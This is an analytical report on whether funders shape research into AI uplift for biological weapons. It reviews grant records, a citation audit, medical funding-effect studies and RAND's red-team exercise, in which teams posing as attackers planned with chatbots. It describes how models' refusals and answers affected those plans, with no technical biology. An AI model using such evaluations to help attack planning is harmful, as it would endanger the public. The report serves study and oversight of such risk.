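# Do Conclusions About AI and Biological Weapons Follow the Money?

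## Who says that funding drives the findings?

Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have studied whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes it easier to produce biological weapons. They are mostly concerned about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text, including scientific papers. A model that can explain laboratory biology to a student can in principle explain it to someone who means harm. How much that would help is an empirical question, and a good deal of policy depends on the answer. US senators have proposed licences for companies that develop advanced AI, and some researchers want limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

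Philanthropists who think AI could cause a catastrophe have funded part of the research on AI and biological risk, and the companies that build the models have funded another part. Critics put forward the capture hypothesis, which is that the funders' interests or beliefs shape the findings.

### Uplift and the control group

The dispute is over uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they have, usually the internet. Suppose researchers randomly split 200 people with no training in biology into two groups of 100 and give them all a written test on planning laboratory work. The first group can search the internet, and the second can also use a chatbot. If 30 people pass in the first group and 36 in the second, the measured uplift is six percentage points.

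The hundred people without the chatbot are the control group. An experimenter who tested only the chatbot users would learn that 36 in 100 passed, but not whether the chatbot accounted for all 36 passes, six of them or none. Even with the control group, the experiment would leave the question open, because luck alone would often produce a gap of six points between groups of a hundred. A control group barred from the internet would also do worse than people do in real life, so the AI would look more useful than it is.

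### Who pays for the research

The largest of the philanthropic funders is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Most of the grants discussed below carry the older name. The organization began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) said that the couple had given over $4 billion through it across all causes, and that other donors had added more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025.

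Biosecurity is a small part of that total. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, and the work it describes is mainly protective equipment, detection of pathogens and screening of DNA orders. The funder openly holds that advances in biotechnology and AI could lead to outbreaks worse than any natural disease, and possibly to human extinction. Critics still need to show that this belief affects results.

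Sentinel Bio is a newer and more opaque funder. In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit that had signed it up to a compact on research funding, described it as a philanthropic fund about to launch. Sentinel Bio says that it pools unrestricted money from philanthropists in Asia, Europe and North America, and that these donors have no influence over its research or grants. Its home page does not name them, so this report treats the origin of the money as unknown. Sentinel Bio also advises donors who give directly. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* entry, a machine-made summary, lists $1,076,000 that an outside donor gave to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on Sentinel Bio's advice.

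The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, also makes grants. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay for tests of their own models and support a joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Governments pay for testing through their own institutes.

Philanthropic and commercial money overlap. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation for Politico, Brendan Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. At the time of the article, one of Open Philanthropy's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy. Even so, critics can point to the same funder whether they suspect a commercial motive or a conviction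 about catastrophe.

### The citation audit

The most detailed version of the accusation came from 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in a single policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, had concluded that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, partly because of biological weapons.

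1a3orn began with two tests that any such argument should pass. Under the "Principle of Substitution", the model must supply information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, such as from textbooks, videos or a search engine. Under the "Blocker Principle", lack of that information must be what actually stops people. 1a3orn drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, where the chief obstacle is getting refined uranium, so controlling uranium does far more good than censoring physics textbooks. If knowledge made up 0.1% of the difficulty of a biological weapon, 1a3orn reasoned, a language model could remove at most that 0.1%.

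The arithmetic is slightly oversimplified. Suppose that one would-be attacker in ten gets the planning right, and that one in a thousand of those then manages the laboratory work. One in 10,000 succeeds. An AI that doubled the first figure would double the number of successes, though only to two in 10,000. So the second test measures how much danger the AI adds, but an AI that helps with only a small share of the difficulty can still have a large proportional effect. The first test needs a similar correction. Several readers objected that public information can still take effort to find and understand, and that a tool that removes the effort may change who tries. This is a fair objection, but it concerns uplift, and only a comparison with people who lack the tool can settle it.

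1a3orn sorted the citations into three groups. One group, background, included two papers on chemistry agents that had much of their competence built in by human experts. It also included a chairperson's statement from a meeting convened by Helena Biosecurity, which mostly cited government documents.

The next group came from AI developers. The policy paper cited OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 to support the claim that models reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but 1a3orn found there only that the model had reworked compounds already described online. Anthropic's evidence was more relevant. The company had worked with biosecurity experts for over 150 hours and concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than internet access alone would. It called the effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress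 much the same. But Anthropic published its judgement without the data, and outsiders could not learn whether the experts had spent about as long looking for the same information by ordinary search. 1a3orn counted this as more than zero evidence, and as the best in the set.

That left two scientific papers. One was an overview with no experiment, whose author acknowledged that it was uncertain whether language models taught such topics better than search engines did. The other described an exercise in which students questioned chatbots, with no control group. Several other documents, including the overview and the Helena statement, cited this exercise, so what looked like a body of literature repeatedly led back to one uncontrolled experiment. A second paper from the same team, published while 1a3orn was writing, also had no control group.

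According to 1a3orn, Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit where two of the student exercise's authors worked, $500,000 to Helena's parent organisation, $77,000 to the overview's author, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Center for AI Safety, which had also cited the student exercise, had received at least $4 million. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* (2024) grant record lists a later grant of another $4 million over three years.

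1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have wanted to learn the truth but mistakenly paid for experiments that could not reveal it. Or it might have wanted, and got, research just good enough to cite in a footnote supporting a policy already decided. 1a3orn allowed for something in between, and later softened the essay's ending in response to criticism.

The audit's methodological argument is strong, but its financial argument is much weaker. The methodological argument does not depend on anyone's motives. An experiment without a control group can show that a chatbot gives alarming answers, but it cannot show that the chatbot adds nothing, so its result is weak evidence either way. On funding, 1a3orn showed that one funder supported the organisations, but not that it commissioned the papers, saw the designs or preferred a result. The audit started from one policy paper and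 the works it cites, and did not compare them with papers on the same question by people without this funding, so it cannot show whether differently funded research was any better.

### Politico on the money in Washington

Three weeks before 1a3orn's essay, Bordelon had described Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. In 2022, the funder had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology advisers in government. More than a dozen fellows focused on AI were working in federal agencies, think tanks and congressional offices, including those of senators who were drafting AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had also given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. Fortune (2023) retold the story a few days later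 and called the influence covert.

RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government, matters most for the question about biological weapons. Bordelon reported that RAND received two gifts in 2023, $5.5 million in April for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both at his discretion. Matheny was prominent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and focuses heavily on catastrophic risk, and he had just joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

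Grant records confirm the first sum but not the second. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* entry lists $5.5 million, which Matheny assigned to a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both list $14 million for the biosecurity gift. Neither explains the difference from Politico's figure, though the gift may have been increased later. Matheny assigned that money to training and to policy and technical research on biosecurity, and neither record names a study of AI uplift.

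The giving continued after the article. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023) shows another $10.5 million in October 2023, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2024) and *RAND Corporation* (2025) show $2.5 million each. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Together these gifts come to $41 million. Longterm Wiki's *RAND* (2026), compiled from the funder's grant list, adds $10 million for AI evaluation and testing in September 2025. The total is a minimum because Open Philanthropy also mentions support in July 2024, and these records don't give the amount.

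The critics in Politico's article mostly objected to such sums for reasons other than false findings. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to distant catastrophe would crowd out present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, came closer to the capture hypothesis when he asked what the claims of long-term risk were based on. In the article, neither critic examined a study of AI and biology.

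In April 2023, the month of the first gift, a senior RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, circulated a proposal for AI licensing that he marked as "not a RAND report" and said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. In September he testified to senators about existential risks from AI, with an emphasis on biosecurity. Since the proposal was already worked out the month the gift arrived, the gift is unlikely to have bought the opinion behind it. The gift may well have gone to people who already held that opinion, which is a different charge and harder to refute.

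The accused organisations denied any influence. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said, "RAND has strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes." The Georgetown centre said it chose its projects and recommendations with full independence. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that many of its grantees on AI policy did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and called the idea of a profit motive misguided. These denials come from interested parties, and they address whether funders dictated conclusions better than whether funders selected people who already agreed with them. Horizon, for instance, said that it did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Yet Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that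 it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

The accusation extended to White House policy in December 2023, when DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised another Politico report, which said that RAND had helped to write President Biden's order on AI, with its reporting requirements for developers. RAND replied that it exists to do research and share it. In an October 2025 post on X, David Sacks, a venture investor then serving as the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic, accusing it of using fear to obtain regulation that suited it. His complaint concerned the company's lobbying in general, not any biological study.

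### What the accused replied to 1a3orn

The comments under 1a3orn's essay contain most of the substantive defence of the papers, some of it from people who had worked on them. Several readers objected that 1a3orn had misdescribed the policy paper, whose authors had not recommended a ban on existing models. One reader quoted their footnote: "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between present and future models, but replied that the authors had been inconsistent. They disclaimed any prediction about the next generation, yet elsewhere in the paper they advised readers to assume that it might be capable enough to pose extreme risks, and they proposed measures for governments to start soon.

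One of the policy paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biological literature and agreed that the paper had stated its case too strongly. Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the audit. 1a3orn had treated the paper as representative because four people in AI policy had praised it, but those four were its co-authors.

A co-author of the second SecureBio paper went further, writing that a control group restricted to Google search "would have substantially increased the methodological rigor of the paper". The team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it, for reasons the co-author did not explain. The co-author accepted that the paper therefore did not show that current open-source models significantly raise the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a language model is more like a cheap expert who can answer a beginner's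 questions than like a library. The co-author added that anyone who expects such models to speed up drug research should explain why harmful biology would be different. 1a3orn answered that general help with laboratory work speeds up everyone, and that a model which explains only innocent biotechnology would serve an attacker nearly as well.

This concession counts against the study, but it also counts against the stronger version of the capture hypothesis. People who set out to supply a funder with a conclusion would have had little reason to admit publicly, in the discussion of a hostile essay, that half of that conclusion did not follow.

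The most direct testimony about the funder's role came from a commenter who had spent a year and a half at a research organisation that Open Philanthropy supported. The commenter could not recall the funder ever asking for specific work, apart from one project of case studies on standards, and guessed that grantees had chosen the topic because it interested people in AI safety. The commenter also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. A researcher there wrote the paper that 1a3orn cited for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to a biological weapon, so the funder's money had reached both sides of the argument at least once. Another reader's explanation was that people who worked on AI had trusted alarming headlines about biology because the subject lay outside their field.

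One complaint came from within the funder's own circle. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (2023) shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter objected that others were ignoring the essay's most important claim. The commenter argued that if Open Philanthropy was paying for poor science, whether through bad oversight or by design, the movement should not support it.

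The hardest reply to assess came from a SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy paid for the work. The employee said that biosecurity researchers often hold back their most persuasive examples because publication could help an attacker. Their confidence would then rest partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check, and the employee admitted that nobody could correct a researcher who had misread a secret example. 1a3orn answered that an organisation which wants laws passed on the strength of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and its funding, and should pay informed opponents to examine its case. The employee welcomed the proposal to pay opponents, but replied that democracies already make laws about nuclear secrets and espionage based on information that the public never sees.

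Critics and defenders largely agreed that the remedy was experiments with a control group. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, were already writing up such an experiment, comparing teams with internet search against teams with search and a language model.

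## What pattern would funding-driven findings leave?

Chatbot experiments with a control group can also test the capture hypothesis, provided that critics say beforehand which results would count against it. That is difficult because the hypothesis covers at least five separate claims, and evidence against one may not weaken the others. Funders may dictate results, pick researchers who already agree with them, or choose the questions and measures. Authors may word their results to suit a funder, or unwelcome results may stay unpublished.

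### Five versions and their predictions

If funders dictate results, the results they dislike should be rare in the research they fund and more common elsewhere. Safety philanthropy, meaning the foundations and donors that fund work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI or pandemics, would presumably dislike a finding that AI adds little to the danger. A study might produce such a finding as a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference between people with AI and people without it. Each null result that these funders' grantees publish counts against the idea that funders dictate results.

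A funder can bias a field's findings just by choosing whom to support, even if it never interferes with the research. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. These heartbeats preceded most heart attacks, so many cardiologists assumed that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown's cautious group at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Other researchers, such as Joel Morganroth, measured only whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded work like Morganroth's, and his measure became the default across the field. A large randomised trial later showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds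 of thousands. Yet Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with industry, and many industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger.

Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, with average success rates of 50% and 45%. The simulated researchers follow the evidence honestly, but their methods differ, and some methods make the worse treatment look better than it is. When a company pays for extra experiments by the researchers whose methods favour its product, those researchers produce more data and train more newcomers. The community then settles on the better treatment less often. The company's money has no such effect if everyone starts with the same method.

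If funders influence findings about AI and biology through their choice of grantees, grantees' conclusions should match the opinions they held before the grant. A null result from such a grantee shows honest reporting, which is consistent with this kind of selection. It is evidence against selection only if the claim is that funders choose people for their methods, because a funder looking for methods that exaggerate the danger would have reason to avoid a control group.

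A funder may be able to shape findings just by choosing the research question. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies of this problem across several fields. Of its 36 articles, 19 showed that industry favours research on things it can sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018). *The Science for Profit Model*, a catalogue of corporate tactics, includes research that may be methodologically sound but is bound to come out "safe" for the company because of its focus. A safety funder could do something similar by paying for tests of whether chatbots answer biology questions well, and never for wet-lab studies, in which people do physical laboratory work. If funders influence findings this way, funded studies should cluster on the steps where AI is most likely to help. A null result on one of those steps suggests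 that the funder did not choose the measure for its result, or chose badly. It is not evidence about why the funder wanted research on AI and pathogens in the first place.

Authors can also please a funder through spin, wording that makes a result sound stronger or more favourable to one side than the data allow. Their data should then look like other researchers' data, but their summaries should favour the funder's position. A null result is no evidence against spin, since authors with an unwelcome null result have the most reason to spin it. To detect spin, a reader has to check whether the conclusion follows from the data.

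If unwelcome results stay unpublished, the literature as a whole could mislead even if every published study is sound. One published null result shows that the funder doesn't block all null results, but it could still block most of them. Testing for this requires comparing the published studies with a list of all the studies researchers began, such as a public registry.

### How medicine measures a funding effect

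Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for decades. They test whether sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies of the same question do, a pattern called the funding effect. Krimsky (2010), in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, gives an example from tobacco research. Scientists who acknowledged the industry's support typically reported that nicotine or smoking improved mental performance, while scientists who reported no such support were more evenly split.

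The largest synthesis is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review pools 75 papers that together compare more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 in 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

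The reviewers found no difference in how sponsored and other trials randomised patients or followed them up, and sponsored trials more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Careless methods therefore did not explain the gap. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often (ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). Spin would produce this mismatch, though the figure rests on only six papers. Finding no flaw in a sponsored study's methods therefore does not rule out an effect of sponsorship.

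The higher rate of favourable results could have other causes. Companies may pay for trials of the drugs they have most reason to believe in, or test them against weak competitors. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that both happen, and controlled for them by comparing trials of exactly the same combinations of psychiatric drugs. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across Oostrom's full sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

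Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen designs to suit their drugs. Sponsored trials resembled the others in length, dosage and patients, though she could check only the features the trials reported. When she added unpublished trials, most of the difference in results disappeared. The difference was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. So for psychiatric drugs, where the comparison is unusually clean, the main problem was that unfavourable trials stayed unpublished.

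### Donors and nuclear policy

Funding bias in medicine is an imperfect guide to philanthropy, because a drug company wants sales while a safety philanthropist has a belief about the future. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* draws a similar distinction, arguing that everyone brings experiences and interests to research, but sponsorship amplifies the interests the sponsor shares. By that reasoning, a philanthropist's money could amplify a belief across a field, although the strongest evidence of bias concerns commercial money.

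Research on nuclear weapons policy is closer to this case, since much of it comes from think tanks that advise governments on catastrophic weapons. *No such thing as a free donation* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) examined the donors of 45 leading foreign-policy think tanks. Companies involved in making or maintaining nuclear weapons had given to 58% of them, and governments that rely on nuclear deterrence had given to 91%. The paper concluded that effectively all the think tanks took money from one or the other, although its percentages leave about three of the 45 unaccounted for.

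Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed nine current or former think-tank staff and four people who had managed grants for funders. One researcher said that a director had cancelled a whole project under pressure from its main funder. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said that recipients know they "might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal". But direct censorship was relatively rare. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, more often by avoiding a topic than by changing a conclusion. Egeland and Pelopidas thought that donors had the most influence by deciding who got the money to write at all.

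These findings fit selection and control over the questions better than dictation, but they are weaker evidence than the drug trials. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and Egeland and Pelopidas did not measure whether think tanks with different donors reached different conclusions. They say they have shown the influence to be plausible but have not proved it.

Interviews can still reveal things that statistics miss. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, recommended using internal documents and interviews with researchers and funders to find out where bias enters. The former grantee's comment under 1a3orn's essay was evidence of this type, though it was one person's recollection of one organisation.

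### Why the uplift studies are too few

Cochrane's method and Oostrom's both need many studies of the same question, and research on AI uplift does not have them. Even the 17 trials of Effexor against Prozac would be too few by themselves to show that funding mattered. If 13 of the 17 were going to favour Effexor regardless of who funded them, there would still be about a 12% chance that no more than one of the three independent trials favoured it.

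An effect as small as the Cochrane average is much harder to detect. Suppose half of neutrally funded uplift studies found something alarming, and safety-funded studies did so 1.27 times as often. By the standard sample-size formula, a reviewer would need about 200 studies in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

To reveal a funding effect, the studies would also have to resemble one another. Trials of an antidepressant test the same molecule and use standard outcomes, but uplift studies test different AI models on different people and tasks, and the models improve within months. If a government institute found more uplift than a philanthropy's grantee had found a year earlier, the newer model would be as good an explanation as the funding. Any comparison therefore has to consider the studies' designs as well as their funders.

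### How much one null result is worth

With so few studies, a reader can only ask how far each result should shift their opinion. To calculate this with Bayes' rule, the reader has to estimate how likely the result would be with and without interference. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a funder dictates results. A dictating funder would let a null appear 20% of the time, and a neutral funder would let one appear 60% of the time. The funder's grantees then publish a null. The chance that the funder dictates is now

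0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

or 25%. A further null cuts it to 10%, if the two studies are independent. Two papers from one team with the same participants would count for little more than one. An alarming result would instead have raised the original 50% to 67%, because a dictating funder would produce one 80% of the time and a neutral funder 40%.

The result depends entirely on the gap between 20% and 60%. If a null result is equally likely either way, belief stays at 50% no matter how many null results appear. This is roughly what happens with spin, and when a funder picks honest researchers for their opinions.

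Unpublished results fall in between. Suppose that 60 of every 100 studies find no uplift and 40 find uplift, and that a funder withholds two-thirds of the null results. Readers then see 20 nulls and 40 findings of uplift, so a third of the published studies are nulls. If a reader thought it 50% likely that the funder was doing this, seeing one published null would lower that only to about 36%.

Critics could fairly argue that the gap is narrower than 20% to 60%, even for a funder that dictates findings. Some experiments are underpowered, meaning they are too small, or have too few successes, to detect an effect of the size that matters. Such an experiment will usually produce a null result whoever pays for it. A funder worried mainly about future models may also not mind a finding that current ones add little. If a dictating funder would let nulls appear 50% of the time, one null would lower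 the reader's belief that the funder dictates findings only from 50% to 45%.

Alarming results alone don't show that funding influenced the research, because honest researchers would also get them if AI really does help people make biological weapons. A run of alarming studies from one funder's grantees suggests influence only if researchers with other funding study the same thing and find that AI helps less.

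### Why AI developers' interests give no clear prediction

Oostrom studied financial incentives partly because she could link them directly to a drug. A manufacturer wants its own drug to outperform the others, but it is much less clear what result an AI developer wants from a biological test.

An alarming result can advertise a model's power. It can also support licensing rules that a large company can afford and smaller or open-source rivals cannot, as Deborah Raji feared. A reassuring result makes it easier to release the model and may spare the company the cost of extra safeguards. Once either result is known, a critic can explain it by self-interest. In the example's terms, the two probabilities are equal, so neither result should change anyone's mind about capture.

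A critic could do better by stating in advance which result a company would prefer. A company that has promised to hold back any model above a certain level of risk has an obvious interest, just before a release, in a result below that level. A company lobbying for licences might prefer a result above it, at least for a competitor's model. But one company can be in both positions in the same month, and then the critic can't predict which result it would prefer.

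### Rules for classifying a study

Giving each study four labels makes it harder to classify studies to suit an argument. Without fixed rules, a critic could call a study captured because of a distant link to a philanthropist, while a defender could call the same study independent.

| Label | Possible values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Safety philanthropy, AI developer, government, other, mixed, unknown | A document that shows who paid for this study |
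| Funder's role | Had a say, had no say, unknown | A document that describes the funder's part in the design, analysis or text |
| Measured result | Uplift, null, mixed, no comparison | The data |
| Authors' conclusion | High risk, low risk, mixed or open | The authors' own summary |

The payer is whoever funded the study itself. Grants to the institution that carried it out are worth noting separately, because a large institution has many funders and its totals don't show who paid for a particular study. RAND, for example, received well over $250 million from the US government in 2018 alone, according to Egeland and Pelopidas. That is several times its recorded gifts from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

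Funding includes help in kind. *Tyrosine kinase inhibitors as an alternative treatment in canine mast cell tumor*, a veterinary review, counts equipment, supplies and discounts as sponsorship, and free use of an AI model is the equivalent here. The review classifies a study as non-sponsored only if the researchers say they had no industry support, and as unclear if they say nothing. By the same rule, if an AI study doesn't disclose its funding, the funder is unknown and the study does not count as independent. Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored if one of the trial's authors worked for its maker, so a study with a developer's employees among its authors counts as developer-funded.

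Mixed funding needs its own category because its effect may differ from that of industry funding alone. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

The funder's role will often be unknown. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Of the 95 trials that declared industry funding, only 20 disclosed the sponsor's role, and just one of those stated that the sponsor had no part in the design and analysis. A general assurance that funders never influence results, such as the one RAND gave Politico, does not establish the funder's role in a particular study. Developer-run studies are the exception, because a company that designs or commissions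 a test of its own model always has a say in the study.

A study's measured result and its stated conclusion need separate labels because spin is a difference between them. A result is labeled "uplift" only if it shows a statistically significant advantage over a control group. A study without a control group is labeled "no comparison". A null result should include its confidence interval if the paper gives one, so that readers don't mistake an underpowered study for reassuring evidence. The conclusion label covers only the models tested, and forecasts about later models go in a separate note.

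## Which safety-funded studies found little or no uplift?

Two controlled experiments, both with null results, are the main evidence that funders concerned about AI and biological weapons don't always get results that support their concerns. RAND ran one in 2023, with teams planning imaginary attacks. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the other in 2025, with beginners working in a laboratory. Active Site named its three funders, including Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics. RAND did not name its donors, so it is uncertain whether safety philanthropy paid for its study.

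### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reported the results of the experiment that RAND and Gryphon Scientific had been writing up when 1a3orn's essay appeared. The researchers tested two language models from the summer of 2023, which they called A and B to avoid judging particular products. Both models are now obsolete, so the scores don't show what current AI can do, but they still bear on whether researchers at RAND were free to publish a reassuring result.

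The 45 participants, 27 researchers from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, worked in teams of three. Each team posed as a group planning a biological attack, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and model A, and one had the internet and model B. These 12 main teams were randomly assigned their resources. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

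Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged whether the biology would work, and the security experts judged the rest of the operation. They met for two days to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores. Mouton and colleagues then multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score, which penalises a plan with one hopeless part. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of only 2.2, although their average is 3.

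| Resources (four teams each) | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |

Plans from teams with AI had an average viability score of 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than plans from teams without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The best result for AI was in operational feasibility, where teams with model A scored 0.88 points higher than internet-only teams, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.14). No team wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

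With only 12 teams, the exercise could easily have missed a real effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. A single unusual team could also shift the averages. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise and got the lowest viability score of the four control teams. Without that scenario, the AI teams' deficit grows from 0.22 points to 0.56.

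Three extra teams, all with AI, showed how much the results depended on who was in the team. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team, made up of language-model specialists, scored highest. However, only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The specialists' high biology score seems to have come from careful reading of academic papers rather than from the chatbot.

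The models also had their usual safeguards. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its users fell back on ordinary search. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The exercise tested the models' knowledge and refusals together, so it could not show how much a model without safeguards would have helped. Someone who wanted the study to alarm people would have had good reason to remove the safeguards.

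Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available in summer 2023. As historical evidence that such attacks are difficult, they cited a database covering 50 years, in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths was zero. (That is about 0.02% of attacks, although the published text gives 0.0001%.) Their conclusion is firmer than an experiment with 12 teams can justify, and if it is wrong, it understates the risk. But they wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that they had not measured how close the models were to being useful.

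Two of the eight scorers worked for RAND and two had ties to Gryphon Scientific. Mouton and colleagues do not say whether the scorers knew which teams had used AI. If the scorers knew, their expectations could have affected the scores, though it is hard to say in which direction.

### What the grant records show about RAND's study

RAND says the money for the study came from "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations". It also thanks AI developers for secure access to the models but doesn't say whether it paid for that access. Under the rules above, both the payer and the funder's role count as unknown.

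Open Philanthropy could have been one of those supporters. A study of chatbots and biological weapons would have suited both the research fund that Jason Matheny set up with Open Philanthropy's April 2023 gift and the biosecurity gift. The October gift, described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, also included a research fund. It came too late to have started the exercise, since the published chat excerpts date from August and September, but it could have paid for later work such as the scoring. These records show that Open Philanthropy's money was available for the study, but none of them names the study or shows that RAND spent the money on it.

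The evidence about the people in charge is better. Jeff Alstott, who had circulated the proposal for AI licensing, oversaw the group of projects that included this one. He testified in the Senate in September 2023, while some of the teams were still questioning the chatbots. Four months later, RAND reported that the chatbots had made no measurable difference to the plans. Alstott's beliefs did not prevent that finding, whoever paid for the study. RAND would also have had trouble quietly dropping the study, because Mouton and colleagues had published their method in 2023.

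Open Philanthropy kept giving to RAND after the null result. The gift in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* came in April, three months later. Open Philanthropy's gift for the Technology and Security Policy Center, which appears to be the centre that Alstott directed, came in August. Open Philanthropy also lists a $5 million gift in 2024, probably the July support for which the records discussed earlier gave no amount. The three gifts total $13.5 million, which suggests that the funder did not punish RAND for the result. But Open Philanthropy may have valued RAND mainly for training policy staff and not cared much about one report on models that were already ageing.

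People in the funder's wider circle publicised the result. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it important to "boost this negative result" because the writer thought they had shared earlier claims about the danger in the movement's monthly newsletter. The post also noted one of the study's weaknesses, its sensitivity to who was on each team.

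### The Active Site laboratory trial

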